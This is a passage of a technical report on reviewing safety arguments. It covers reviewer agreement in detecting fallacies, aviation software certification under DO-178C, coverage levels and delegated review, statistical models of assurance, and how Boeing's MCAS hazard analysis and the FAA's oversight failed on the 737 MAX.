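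The two readers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies, or 18 per cent. Part of the disagreement arose because the case on vertical distance contains the same faulty inference 15 times, and reader A stopped marking it after the first few, while reader B marked every instance. If reader A had marked them all, the two would have agreed on 19 of the 45, or 42 per cent. But if the repeated inference counts as a single flaw, they agreed on only 5 of 31, or 16 per cent. Each reader also marked two passages in the vertical distance case for ambiguous language, but they chose different passages.

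The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both readers missed. Counting the repeated inference once, reader A found 24 flaws and reader B found 12, including 5 of reader A's 24, or about 21 per cent. If reader B was equally likely to find any flaw, B's 12 would also be about 21 per cent of the true total, making that total about 58. On this estimate, the two readers together missed nearly half the flaws. The true total could be higher, because obvious flaws are easy for both readers to find and so inflate the overlap. It could also be lower if the readers were good at spotting different things. Reader A had more training in logic and found a greater variety of fallacies.

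These numbers come from two researchers, not professional assessors, who judged only the reasoning and not whether the systems were safe. Two of the three cases were also preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues wanted to collect fallacies rather than measure agreement, though they called the difference between the readers significant. The study is good evidence that one careful reader can miss many fallacies, though only weak evidence for any particular detection rate.

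### Judging alone before conferring

Greenwell's readers worked in a sensible order, because discussion can destroy the advantage of having more than one reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. If three of them work separately and their chances are independent, they will together find

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent

of the flaws. If they read the case together and look mainly where the most senior person points, they may not do much better than 40 per cent. Real reviewers share some training and blind spots, so separate reading will gain them less than the formula suggests, but conferring first can only make them more alike.

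Reviewers who speak first also affect what others are willing to say. Reader B found no fallacies in the case for the waste store. If B had said so at the start, reader A might have decided that two pieces of missing evidence were not worth mentioning. Separate lists also record who found what, which is needed to estimate how many flaws the whole group missed.

Discussion is useful once the readers have completed their lists. Reader A marked a third fallacy in the case for the waste store, but the two readers later agreed that the reasoning was sound. One practitioner interviewed by Diemert's team thought the best source of confidence was "a big open discussion" between several reviewers and the authors. Such a meeting can settle which objections are correct, but a reviewer who arrives without a written list may adopt the authors' view. Greenwell and colleagues did not compare separate reading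 with group reading, so the argument for judging alone first rests on this reasoning rather than on a measured improvement.

### Formal and informal arguments

Some computer scientists hope to miss fewer flaws by writing arguments in symbolic logic that software can check. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon searched four digital libraries for such proposals and selected 20 papers. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. Graydon considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and suggests experiments to answer it.

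Formal checking would probably have exposed some of the fallacies in Greenwell's sample. For example, no software could derive "the training design is valid" from "somebody has specified the training" unless the author added a premise to connect them. A reader could then examine that premise, but would still have to notice that it was doubtful.

Formality could make review worse. Graydon points out that it limits the audience to people who can read formal logic, which may exclude an aircraft mechanic who knows that a pipe leaks. A comparison would therefore have to count the flaws that reviewers no longer find as well as those that software finds.

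### What practitioners report

Most of the remaining evidence is self-reported. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, all of whom had used some kind of review. Twelve had used defeaters and nine checklists. Only five described examining each step to see whether the premises supported the conclusion, and they usually contrasted this with reviews that checked spelling, grammar or notation.

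One interviewee's organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product. The first time it looked for doubts, it found "something like 25 problems" that it had not seen before, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. This is a good reason to try the method, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method, because any second careful look at a familiar product might have found some of the same problems. The number is also one person's recollection, and nobody checked how serious the problems were.

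The interviewees also complained that they did not know when to stop looking for defeaters, and some worried that any left in a finished case would invite undue criticism. An author can often turn an ordinary claim into a defeater by rewording it, which makes a case look more thoroughly challenged than it is. Thirteen of the 19 interviewees named extra work as an obstacle to checking a case properly. One felt that engineers rely too much on peer review.

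Most of the enthusiasm for eliminative argumentation also comes from people who practise it. Viger and colleagues cite an earlier report by Diemert and Joyce, who used the method on seven industrial systems and found that it increased confidence in the cases and helped independent assessors. Both also worked on the CERN study, and Diemert led the interviews. Their experience is valuable, but confidence is a poor measure of how well a review detects flaws, because a reviewer who misses a flaw can still be confident.

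Better records would help to separate the two. Gohar and colleagues propose Defeater Cards, which list 16 things that developers should document about defeaters, including how they were discovered and the expertise of the people involved. The items are organised around the questions who, what, when, where, why and how. If many projects kept such records, researchers could compare what stepwise reviews, counter-cases and other methods find in practice, although they still could not count the flaws that nobody found.

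To measure how many flaws each form of challenge finds, researchers need an experiment with known flaws. They could plant flaws in a realistic case, assign reviewers at random to different forms of challenge, and record how many each group found and how long it took. None of the studies described above did this, so they cannot give a true detection rate or show that one form of challenge finds more flaws than another. One obstacle is that companies usually keep their assurance cases secret. The CERN case is public and has 506 elements, so it would be a reasonable place to start.

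## How aircraft software and systems are reviewed for certification

Civil aviation has reviewed critical software for decades, but rarely with assurance cases. A company that wants approval for airliner software usually follows DO-178C, a guidance document that lists what the company has to show. The first version appeared in 1982. RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, completed the current one in 2011.

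The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as one way to comply with their rules. A company may propose another way, which could be an explicit assurance case, but the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) describes the DO-178 series as the typical choice. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a company that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level. Kelly's complaint that older regulations gave rules without reasons largely applies to these objectives too.

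### Correct software and safe requirements

DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements, while ARP 4754, now in revision B, addresses whether those requirements make the aircraft safe. A companion document, ARP 4761, describes safety assessment methods. The *DO-178C Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells software testing tools, outlines how the guidelines fit together. Engineers first analyse how the aircraft's functions could fail and how severe the effects would be. The severity determines a level of assurance, which they then assign to the hardware and software involved.

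Suppose a company is writing software for a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing by redirecting engine thrust forward. If the reverser deployed in flight, the crew could lose control, so the safety engineers classify this failure as catastrophic and assign the software to Level A, the most demanding level.

As Rushby explains, US regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and FAA guidance suggests a figure of about one in a billion flight hours. The figures for hazardous and major failures, the next most severe categories, are one in 10 million and one in 100,000. The regulations also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

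Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. A regulator could rely on freedom from faults instead, but if it assumes that faulty software is certain to fail, the company has to show that the probability of a fault is below one in a billion. Rushby calls this "completely implausible". DO-178C requires the company to satisfy a list of objectives, which is longer for more critical software, and sets no failure rate.

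### Objectives and independence

An objective is something the company has to show, such as that the software's requirements are accurate and consistent. The coverage column in the table below gives the strictest measure of how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
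| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |

Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has no objectives.

Published counts of the objectives that need independence disagree. Rushby gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, each three higher than the figure in the table. His counts probably include three objectives about dealing with the certification authority, which apply at every level. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* does not include this group among those that can require independence. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA, lists 13 verification objectives that need independence at Level B. Five quality assurance objectives bring the total to 18, matching the table. The table's figure of 30 for Level A comes from subtracting the same three objectives from Rushby's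 count.

In the verification of aircraft software, independence means only that someone other than the developer of an item checks it. LDRA reports that the official supporting document for DO-178C requires neither a separate company nor a separate reporting line, so a colleague with the same manager and deadline can qualify. The person who writes a piece of code must not write the tests of its detailed design, but may write tests of the software's high-level requirements. A suitable software tool can replace the second person. For quality assurance staff, independence also requires the authority to get problems corrected.

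Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more objectives need independence. One new objective is the stricter coverage measure. The other concerns the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the computer. If the compiler adds instructions that engineers cannot trace to the source code, the company has to verify those too.

### How the coverage threshold rises

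The coverage measures are thresholds for evidence, and the thrust reverser illustrates how they differ. Suppose it should deploy only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or a mechanic has switched on a maintenance override.

| Test | On the ground? | Lever pulled? | Override on? | Should the reverser deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
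| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

- **Statement coverage**, for Level C, means that the tests run every statement in the program. Test 1 is enough, because it runs the command to deploy.
- **Decision coverage**, for Level B, also means that every decision comes out both ways. Tests 1 and 2 achieve this.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)**, for Level A, also means that the tests show each condition changing the outcome by itself. This takes all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the lever, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override.

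If the programmer reads the override signal backwards, the program treats "off" as "on". It still passes tests 1 and 2, which would be enough for Level B, but it fails test 3 because the reverser deploys when nobody has pulled the lever. Passing every test is therefore stronger evidence under the stricter measure.

MC/DC cannot reveal a condition that everyone forgot. Under DO-178C, only tests based on the requirements count towards coverage. If the requirements did not say that the aircraft must be on the ground before the thrust reverser deploys, the programmer could omit that condition from the code and the testers could omit it from the tests. Coverage would be complete and the software would meet its requirements, but the reverser could deploy in flight. Only the safety assessment under ARP 4754 could be expected to catch this mistake.

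The practical benefit of MC/DC is also less clear than its place at the top of the scale suggests. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the latest revision, says that engineers discuss exactly what the measure means and how to apply it much more than how it helps detect errors. The revision also changed the definition to allow a more flexible version that regulators had already accepted.

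### The assurance case inside DO-178C

Holloway and Graydon, who had earlier found counterexamples to methods of calculating confidence, wanted to reconstruct the assurance case that DO-178C implies but never sets out. They kept as close as possible to the text and did not guess at reasons that it left out. For Level D, the main argument has a single reasoning step:

*The software's high-level requirements correctly develop the system's requirements, and the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements; therefore the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.*

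A second argument gives reasons to trust the first. It covers planning, checks on the verification work, version control, quality assurance and communication with the regulator. Higher levels add further claims to these two arguments.

The subclaims in the main argument are about correctness, but the conclusion is about safety. The step from correctness to safety works only if a separate process has already put everything necessary for safety into the system's requirements. Holloway and Graydon consider the step justified in aviation because such a process exists. They add that this assumption is so hard to find in the text that some critics of DO-178C seem unaware of it. DO-178C alone would serve developers in another industry poorly if they write their own requirements.

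The reasons for individual objectives are harder to reconstruct. At Level D, the company must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system's requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced to their source. Level C adds three more objectives, including that the requirements be verifiable. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why the first three objectives are enough at Level D but not at Level C. Holloway and Graydon could therefore only restate the rule that satisfying the listed objectives is sufficient.

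The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale. According to Holloway and Graydon, its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little on why, and even less on why objectives were assigned to particular levels. As it stands, the reconstructed case would fail Rushby's test of soundness because its reasoning steps are not deductive. To make them deductive, Holloway and Graydon would have had to invent reasons that the committee never adopted.

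The objectives may still be good, since a committee of experienced engineers can agree on a sensible precaution for different reasons. But when those reasons aren't recorded, a reviewer has trouble judging a proposed substitute. Holloway (2015) points out in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* that it is hard to know which evidence matters most, or what a company could change or omit without harm.

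Rushby suggests using probability models to supply some of the missing reasons. For example, a model of testing with a fallible oracle supports the objective that requirements be verifiable. Evidence that a specification is easy to test raises the score on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure from 0.49 to 0.76, although it barely changes the final belief that the software is correct. The result depends on the probabilities Rushby assumed.

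### One piece of software through review

Reviewers follow a project from its plans to its final records. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes evaluation at four stages of development. These stages, which engineers usually call "stages of involvement", cover planning, development, verification and final certification.

**Planning.** The company developing the thrust reverser, which regulators call the applicant, writes five plans covering development, verification, version control, quality assurance and how it will show compliance. The FAA or EASA, or an engineer authorized to act for the regulator, reviews the plans. A reviewer can object to the proposed method before the company has written much code. This partly avoids the problem Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which outside reviewers arrive near the end.

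When a project includes a feature that existing guidance does not cover, the FAA writes an issue paper that records the question, the positions of the company and the regulator, and how they resolve it. EASA's equivalent is a certification review item. Issues raised on one project can later lead to guidance for all projects. For example, some aircraft software reads its settings from a separate file that engineers can change without changing the program. European regulators dealt with such files through review items on individual projects until the committee added objectives for them to DO-178C.

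**Development.** The reviewer takes samples, which the FAA calls the primary means of assessing compliance. For the thrust reverser, the reviewer might choose the requirement that it stay locked in flight and follow that requirement through the design, source code, finished program, tests and test results, looking for missing or contradictory links. The reviewer can work from documents alone or visit the company. The FAA notes that a visit also gives access to the engineers and test equipment.

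Reviewers sample requirements to keep the work manageable, so they cannot vouch directly for the ones they don't examine. The sample is mainly a check on whether the company follows its own process. If one sampled requirement has no test, the reviewer has reason to suspect that others lack tests too.

In the verification review, the reviewer examines test results, coverage and the records of who checked what. Suppose the programmer who wrote the locking code also wrote the tests of its detailed design. At Level A, this breaks the rule on independence, even if every test passed. The reviewer records a finding, which identifies an objective the company has not met, and the company has to correct the problem, perhaps by having someone else write and run new tests.

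Before an official FAA test of the system, an FAA engineer must establish that the software complies with its approved design and plans, or that an authorised engineer has approved it. An FAA inspector then checks that the files came from the controlled library, that staff followed the approved instructions for building and loading the program, and that the version numbers match on the actual equipment. Rushby's small software example failed a similar version check because the version records were missing.

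For final certification, the company submits a summary of its work and an index that identifies the exact version of the software. The reviewer checks that the company has resolved earlier findings and dealt acceptably with any remaining problems. The regulator, or someone acting for it, then approves the software as part of a particular product, so the company cannot simply put the same code into a different aircraft. Holloway and Graydon see some wisdom in approving software this way, because they found that whether the supporting arguments are adequate depends on project details that DO-178C cannot contain.

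FAA policy allows some variation in the four stages. A 2017 revision of the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* removed part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility. Under the 2018 version, the scope and number of reviews depend on factors such as the software's level, complexity and novelty, and the company's experience. The FAA qualifies the number of reviews with "if any", so it may not review a routine project itself.

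### Designees and delegated organisations

US law lets the FAA delegate much of this work. A designated engineering representative is an individual engineer, either a consultant or a manufacturer's employee, whom the FAA authorises to make certain findings. Larger manufacturers can obtain an organization designation authorization, under which a unit of their own staff makes findings for the FAA.

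Under the FAA's 2018 guidelines, properly authorised designees may carry out document reviews and visits. A designated engineer can also approve the version of the software that the company will use in official tests by signing a statement that the software complies with the regulations. How closely the FAA gets involved depends partly on the designees' availability and experience. The FAA can also use its own reviews to monitor the designees.

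A colleague of the programmer might therefore check a test result for the thrust reverser, and a designated engineer on the company's payroll might then review it. An FAA engineer may also sample the result, but may never look at it. The first two reviewers know the system well, but their employer wants approval. Only the FAA engineer is independent in the stricter sense of not answering to the people who produced the evidence.

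In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress tightened the rules for delegated organisations. The FAA must now individually approve new members of these units who work on certifying aircraft, instead of leaving the choice to the manufacturer. The law also forbids supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with the members' work for the FAA, although the manufacturer still pays the members' salaries.

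Europe divides the work similarly but under a different legal form. EASA approves a manufacturer's design organisation, whose own verification engineers check compliance. EASA then decides, according to risk, which parts of a project to examine itself.

### Where reviewers can raise doubts

A reviewer who thinks the evidence for the thrust reverser is too weak can show that the tests did not achieve MC/DC, or that the wrong person checked them, but cannot normally refuse approval on the grounds that MC/DC itself is too lenient. That argument had to be made to the committee, which met from 2005 to 2011. Even the committee was instructed to stay compatible with the 1992 version unless there was a good reason to change, so many of today's thresholds are much older than the software they apply to.

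Fixing the thresholds in advance stops a company from choosing one to suit its results and holds its competitors to the same standard. A reviewer can also defend an unpopular finding by pointing to an objective that the company agreed to satisfy.

Some thresholds remain open to argument on each project. For example, a company can offer the service history of existing software in place of some other evidence. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, the guide to the revision, no fixed number of hours is required, but a company claiming more credit needs more history. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C requires "accurate" requirements without defining the word. Under the standard, records should be complete, but no objective requires the company to demonstrate this for every record. Holloway and Graydon suggest that companies may report needing very different amounts of effort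 to gain approval because assessors demand different things.

Doubts about missing hazards mainly concern the system safety assessment, where a checklist helps less. A reviewer has to know a good deal about thrust reversers, or imagine the failure independently, to notice that the engineers overlooked a way for the reverser to deploy in flight.

A mistake here also weakens the software review that follows. If the safety engineers wrongly decide that a reverser failure would be minor, they assign the software Level D. The company then has to satisfy 26 objectives instead of 71, with no requirement for code coverage. A reviewer who knows only DO-178C could check all 26 carefully and find nothing wrong.

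DO-178C provides one way for the software team to pass doubts back to the safety engineers. Programmers often have to add requirements, called derived requirements, that do not come directly from the system's requirements. For example, they might make the software ignore any signal from the reverser lever that lasts less than a fifth of a second, to filter out electrical noise. The company must send derived requirements to the safety engineers, who can ask whether the filter might also hide a real command or delay the reverser from locking again. This works only if the programmers recognise that they have added a requirement and the safety engineers understand its effects. Holloway and Graydon question whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely tied to the rest of the aircraft.

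## What the aircraft safety record and the 737 MAX show about review

Airliners have relied on software for critical functions for decades, and no known investigation has traced a catastrophic failure to faulty code assured to Level A. Rushby thinks a theory of assurance has to explain why aircraft certification has succeeded.

The record covers only software that fails to meet its requirements. It therefore excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, because the software involved met its requirements. The record also leaves out near misses. In October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a pilot command, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data, and airlines returned thousands of aircraft to an earlier version of the software. Under this narrow definition, the record still stood at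 the start of 2026.

### Why testing cannot explain the record

If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is about 50 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby use this rule to show that testing alone could not establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because the tests would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

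Regulators therefore need some reason to trust the software before testing starts. Rushby gives the example of nuclear protection systems. The probability that a system fails when needed is the probability that it is faulty multiplied by the probability that it fails if faulty. Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that every system was faulty, so developers had to show by testing that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the regulators had been 90 per cent confident that a system had no faults, testing to show that it would fail less than once in 100 demands would have given the same assurance at much less cost.

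Even this would not help an aircraft manufacturer enough. With 90 per cent confidence, it would still have to show that faulty software fails less than once in 100 million hours. Rushby therefore relies on the formula already used to set a threshold for the top claim, which gives the chance that software survives the whole life of a fleet:

*psrv*(*n*) = *pnf* + (1 − *pnf*)(1 − *pF|f*)ⁿ

Here *psrv*(*n*) is the chance of surviving *n* flights without a critical failure, *pnf* is the chance that the software is nonfaulty, and *pF|f* is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight.

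The table gives some results when *pnf* is 0.9.

| Chance that faulty software fails on a flight | Number of flights | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One billion | 94% |
| One in a million | One billion | 90% |
| One in a million | 10,000 | 99.9% |

If faulty software fails once in a million flights, it is almost certain to fail at some point in a billion. The chance of a billion flights without a failure is therefore about 90 per cent, which is the chance that the software has no faults. Over 10,000 flights, however, the software will probably not fail even if it is faulty.

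On the first day, a regulator needs confidence only in the first few months of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in a billion flights. Strigini and Povyakalo, whose work Rushby uses, proved that if *pnf* is above 0.9, then even in the worst case the chance of surviving *n* flights is well above the 90 per cent minimum once more than a tenth of those flights have passed without a failure. A thousand successful test flights can therefore support a prediction about nearly 10,000 flights, and those flights, if they pass without a failure, can support a prediction about nearly 100,000. It takes about six such steps to get from a thousand flights to a billion.

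Successful service also raises confidence that the software has no faults, by an amount that depends on how often faulty software would fail. If it would fail once in a million flights, five million flights without a failure raise confidence from 90 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. If it would fail once in a billion, the same flights leave confidence at about 90 per cent.

Rushby knows of no other credible scientific account of how certification works in practice. But the model shows only that 90 per cent confidence would be enough, not that reviewers are entitled to that much. The method also exposes the first passengers to a risk that nobody has measured, and it relies on people to respond well when something goes wrong. Rushby cites a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs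 are imperfect.

The meaning of "nonfaulty" also matters. For a whole system, Rushby requires four things to be true:

1. The written requirements capture what the customer wants.
2. Whatever the engineers have assumed about the system's surroundings is correct.
3. A system built to the specification would meet the requirements, as long as those assumptions hold.
4. The finished system does what the specification says, under the same assumptions.

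DO-178C covers only the last two. A program can pass every check in it and still cause a crash because somebody was wrong about the first two, as happened with the 737 MAX.

### What MCAS did

Two investigations give the fullest accounts of the 737 MAX's certification. A team from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Readers may want to discount the House report's judgments about motives, but it quotes Boeing's internal emails at length, and the international team reached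 similar conclusions about the engineering.

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it gets too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. During one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although regulations require a smooth response. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

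At first, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

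Boeing had already used a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had less power over the stabiliser and moved it only once per activation. A pilot could also switch it off just by pulling back on the stick.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

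### How Boeing classified the hazard

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's safety analysis classed an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic. A hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than about one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range. The system itself then needed a failure probability of only one in 10,000. The review team said this was not a standard way to show compliance. For ordinary flight, Boeing classed a malfunction as "major", which is lower still.

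The classification affected the design. Regulations forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could not have justified relying on one sensor if it had classified an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic.

Boeing thought the malfunction was less serious because it expected pilots to correct it within four seconds, allowing one second to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. But the full movement of 2.5 degrees takes just over nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face all of it.

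The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. The three-second reaction time dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer times, even for events they expected. Yet the guidance required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Boeing had used an accepted figure without asking whether it was true.

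Boeing also analysed combinations of failures, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only the worst one, in which one sensor was lost and the other was wrong. It had already classified this combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. This left out a single faulty sensor, which is less severe on paper but much more likely, and which occurred in both crashes. The faulty sensor set off other flight-deck alarms at the same time, and Boeing had not properly considered whether they would distract the crew from what MCAS was doing.

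Boeing then changed the design without updating the safety analysis. The analysis covered Revision C of the requirements, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing added the low-speed function in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. In Rushby's small software example, test results are worthless if a programmer changes the code after the last test. Boeing's safety analysis likewise applied to an earlier version of the design, and a reviewer could have found this by comparing revision letters.

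### Who reviewed MCAS

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. It had to supervise a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf, and also review the work it had not delegated to them. It had two technical staff for each type of aircraft, and some of these were new engineers with limited experience.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA originally kept approval of the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016, it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

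Boeing's lawyers told the committee that the company had repeatedly informed the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. Boeing also said FAA staff had watched the more powerful version during flight tests. Both statements may well be true. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agrees that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but found that the information was scattered across many documents and went to groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Boeing kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal documents.

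The FAA reached much the same conclusion in a draft review after the first crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The draft review found that an independent reviewer could not have effectively reviewed the safety assessment on its own or understood how MCAS connected with other systems. Access to many documents helps little if no reviewer can assemble the argument from them. An assurance case might have helped, because it would have had to state in one place why a single faulty sensor was acceptable.

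The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers about the aircraft, none of them specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the aircraft's pitch. It also says that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved.

### Doubts that stopped inside Boeing

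Boeing staff identified most of the 737 MAX's dangers before it entered service. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what happened to their concerns.

| Date | Doubt | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never told the FAA |
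| December 2015 | A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| June 2016 | An adviser in Boeing's delegated unit asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong |
| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, though a pilot fighting MCAS might end up with the stabiliser far out of position |

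Each of these doubts was a defeater for the claim that pilots could cope with an MCAS malfunction. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, that claim would have stayed unsupported until somebody resolved the doubts. Boeing's staff instead raised them by email, where a confident reply was enough to end the discussion. A test with a false sensor reading would have shown that MCAS did not shut down.

At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the simulator result, and none reported it. Not all of this withholding broke the rules. Boeing said that nothing required it to give the FAA the documents containing the result, and the committee concluded that Congress should create such a requirement.

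The decision to make MCAS more powerful also shows that a signature can be weak evidence that the signer understood the risks. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change on the advice of the programme's engineers. He later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found a slow response to it catastrophic.

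Boeing had commercial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. In 2013, employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA approved this. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 aircraft with an option on 191 more, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful MCAS, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request did.

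In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Koopman requires reviewers to be competent and to have no stake in the answer, and these employees met only the first requirement. Several people at Boeing understood the danger well enough to ask about it, whereas the Nimrod's independent adviser failed to read the reports.

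### Correct code and unsafe requirements

The usual summary of the 737 MAX is that the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. This is right about the code, since MCAS pushed the nose down when the sensor reported a high angle of attack, as its detailed requirements specified. MCAS would have passed even a perfect set of tests based on those requirements.

However, Boeing also had broader requirements, which MCAS did not meet. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points to internal design requirements that MCAS should not interfere with recovery from a dive or have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane", and in the crashes it did both. The error was therefore partly a gap between the detailed requirements and the broader ones. Reviewers could have found it by asking whether a system that met the detailed requirements would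 still meet the broader ones when a sensor failed.

Another fault on the same aircraft is evidence against the software checks themselves. Every 737 MAX should have had an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's supplier linked the alert to an optional display, so more than 80 per cent of the aircraft had no working alert. Boeing missed the problem when it tested the software in July 2015. It discovered the fault in August 2017, after the aircraft had entered service, and planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. The FAA said the alert was not necessary for safety, so the fault does not contradict the record for Level A software. But it shows that an obvious mismatch between the approved design and the working product can get through testing and certification.

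Rushby argues that the 737 MAX does not invalidate the statistical model, because MCAS appears to have violated "every principle and process of safety engineering and assurance". This defence is partly justified, since no model of good practice can ensure that people follow it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found many places where Boeing's process did not meet the objectives of ARP 4754A, the aviation guidance on developing safe systems that Boeing had chosen to follow.

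But the FAA's draft review identified no failures to comply with its regulations, and the international team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for certifying changes to an existing design. If the official process can approve an aircraft like this, a regulator cannot assume that certification alone justifies the model's 90 per cent confidence. Defenders of the record also cannot count every certified aircraft that flies safely as a success for the process and then say the process was not really followed whenever one crashes.

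### Reforms since 2020

The 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. Before it returned to service, the FAA asked an independent team of aircraft safety, systems and flight test experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, which now compares both sensors. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the team's task. The team had an advantage over the original reviewers because it knew which system to examine and what that system had done.

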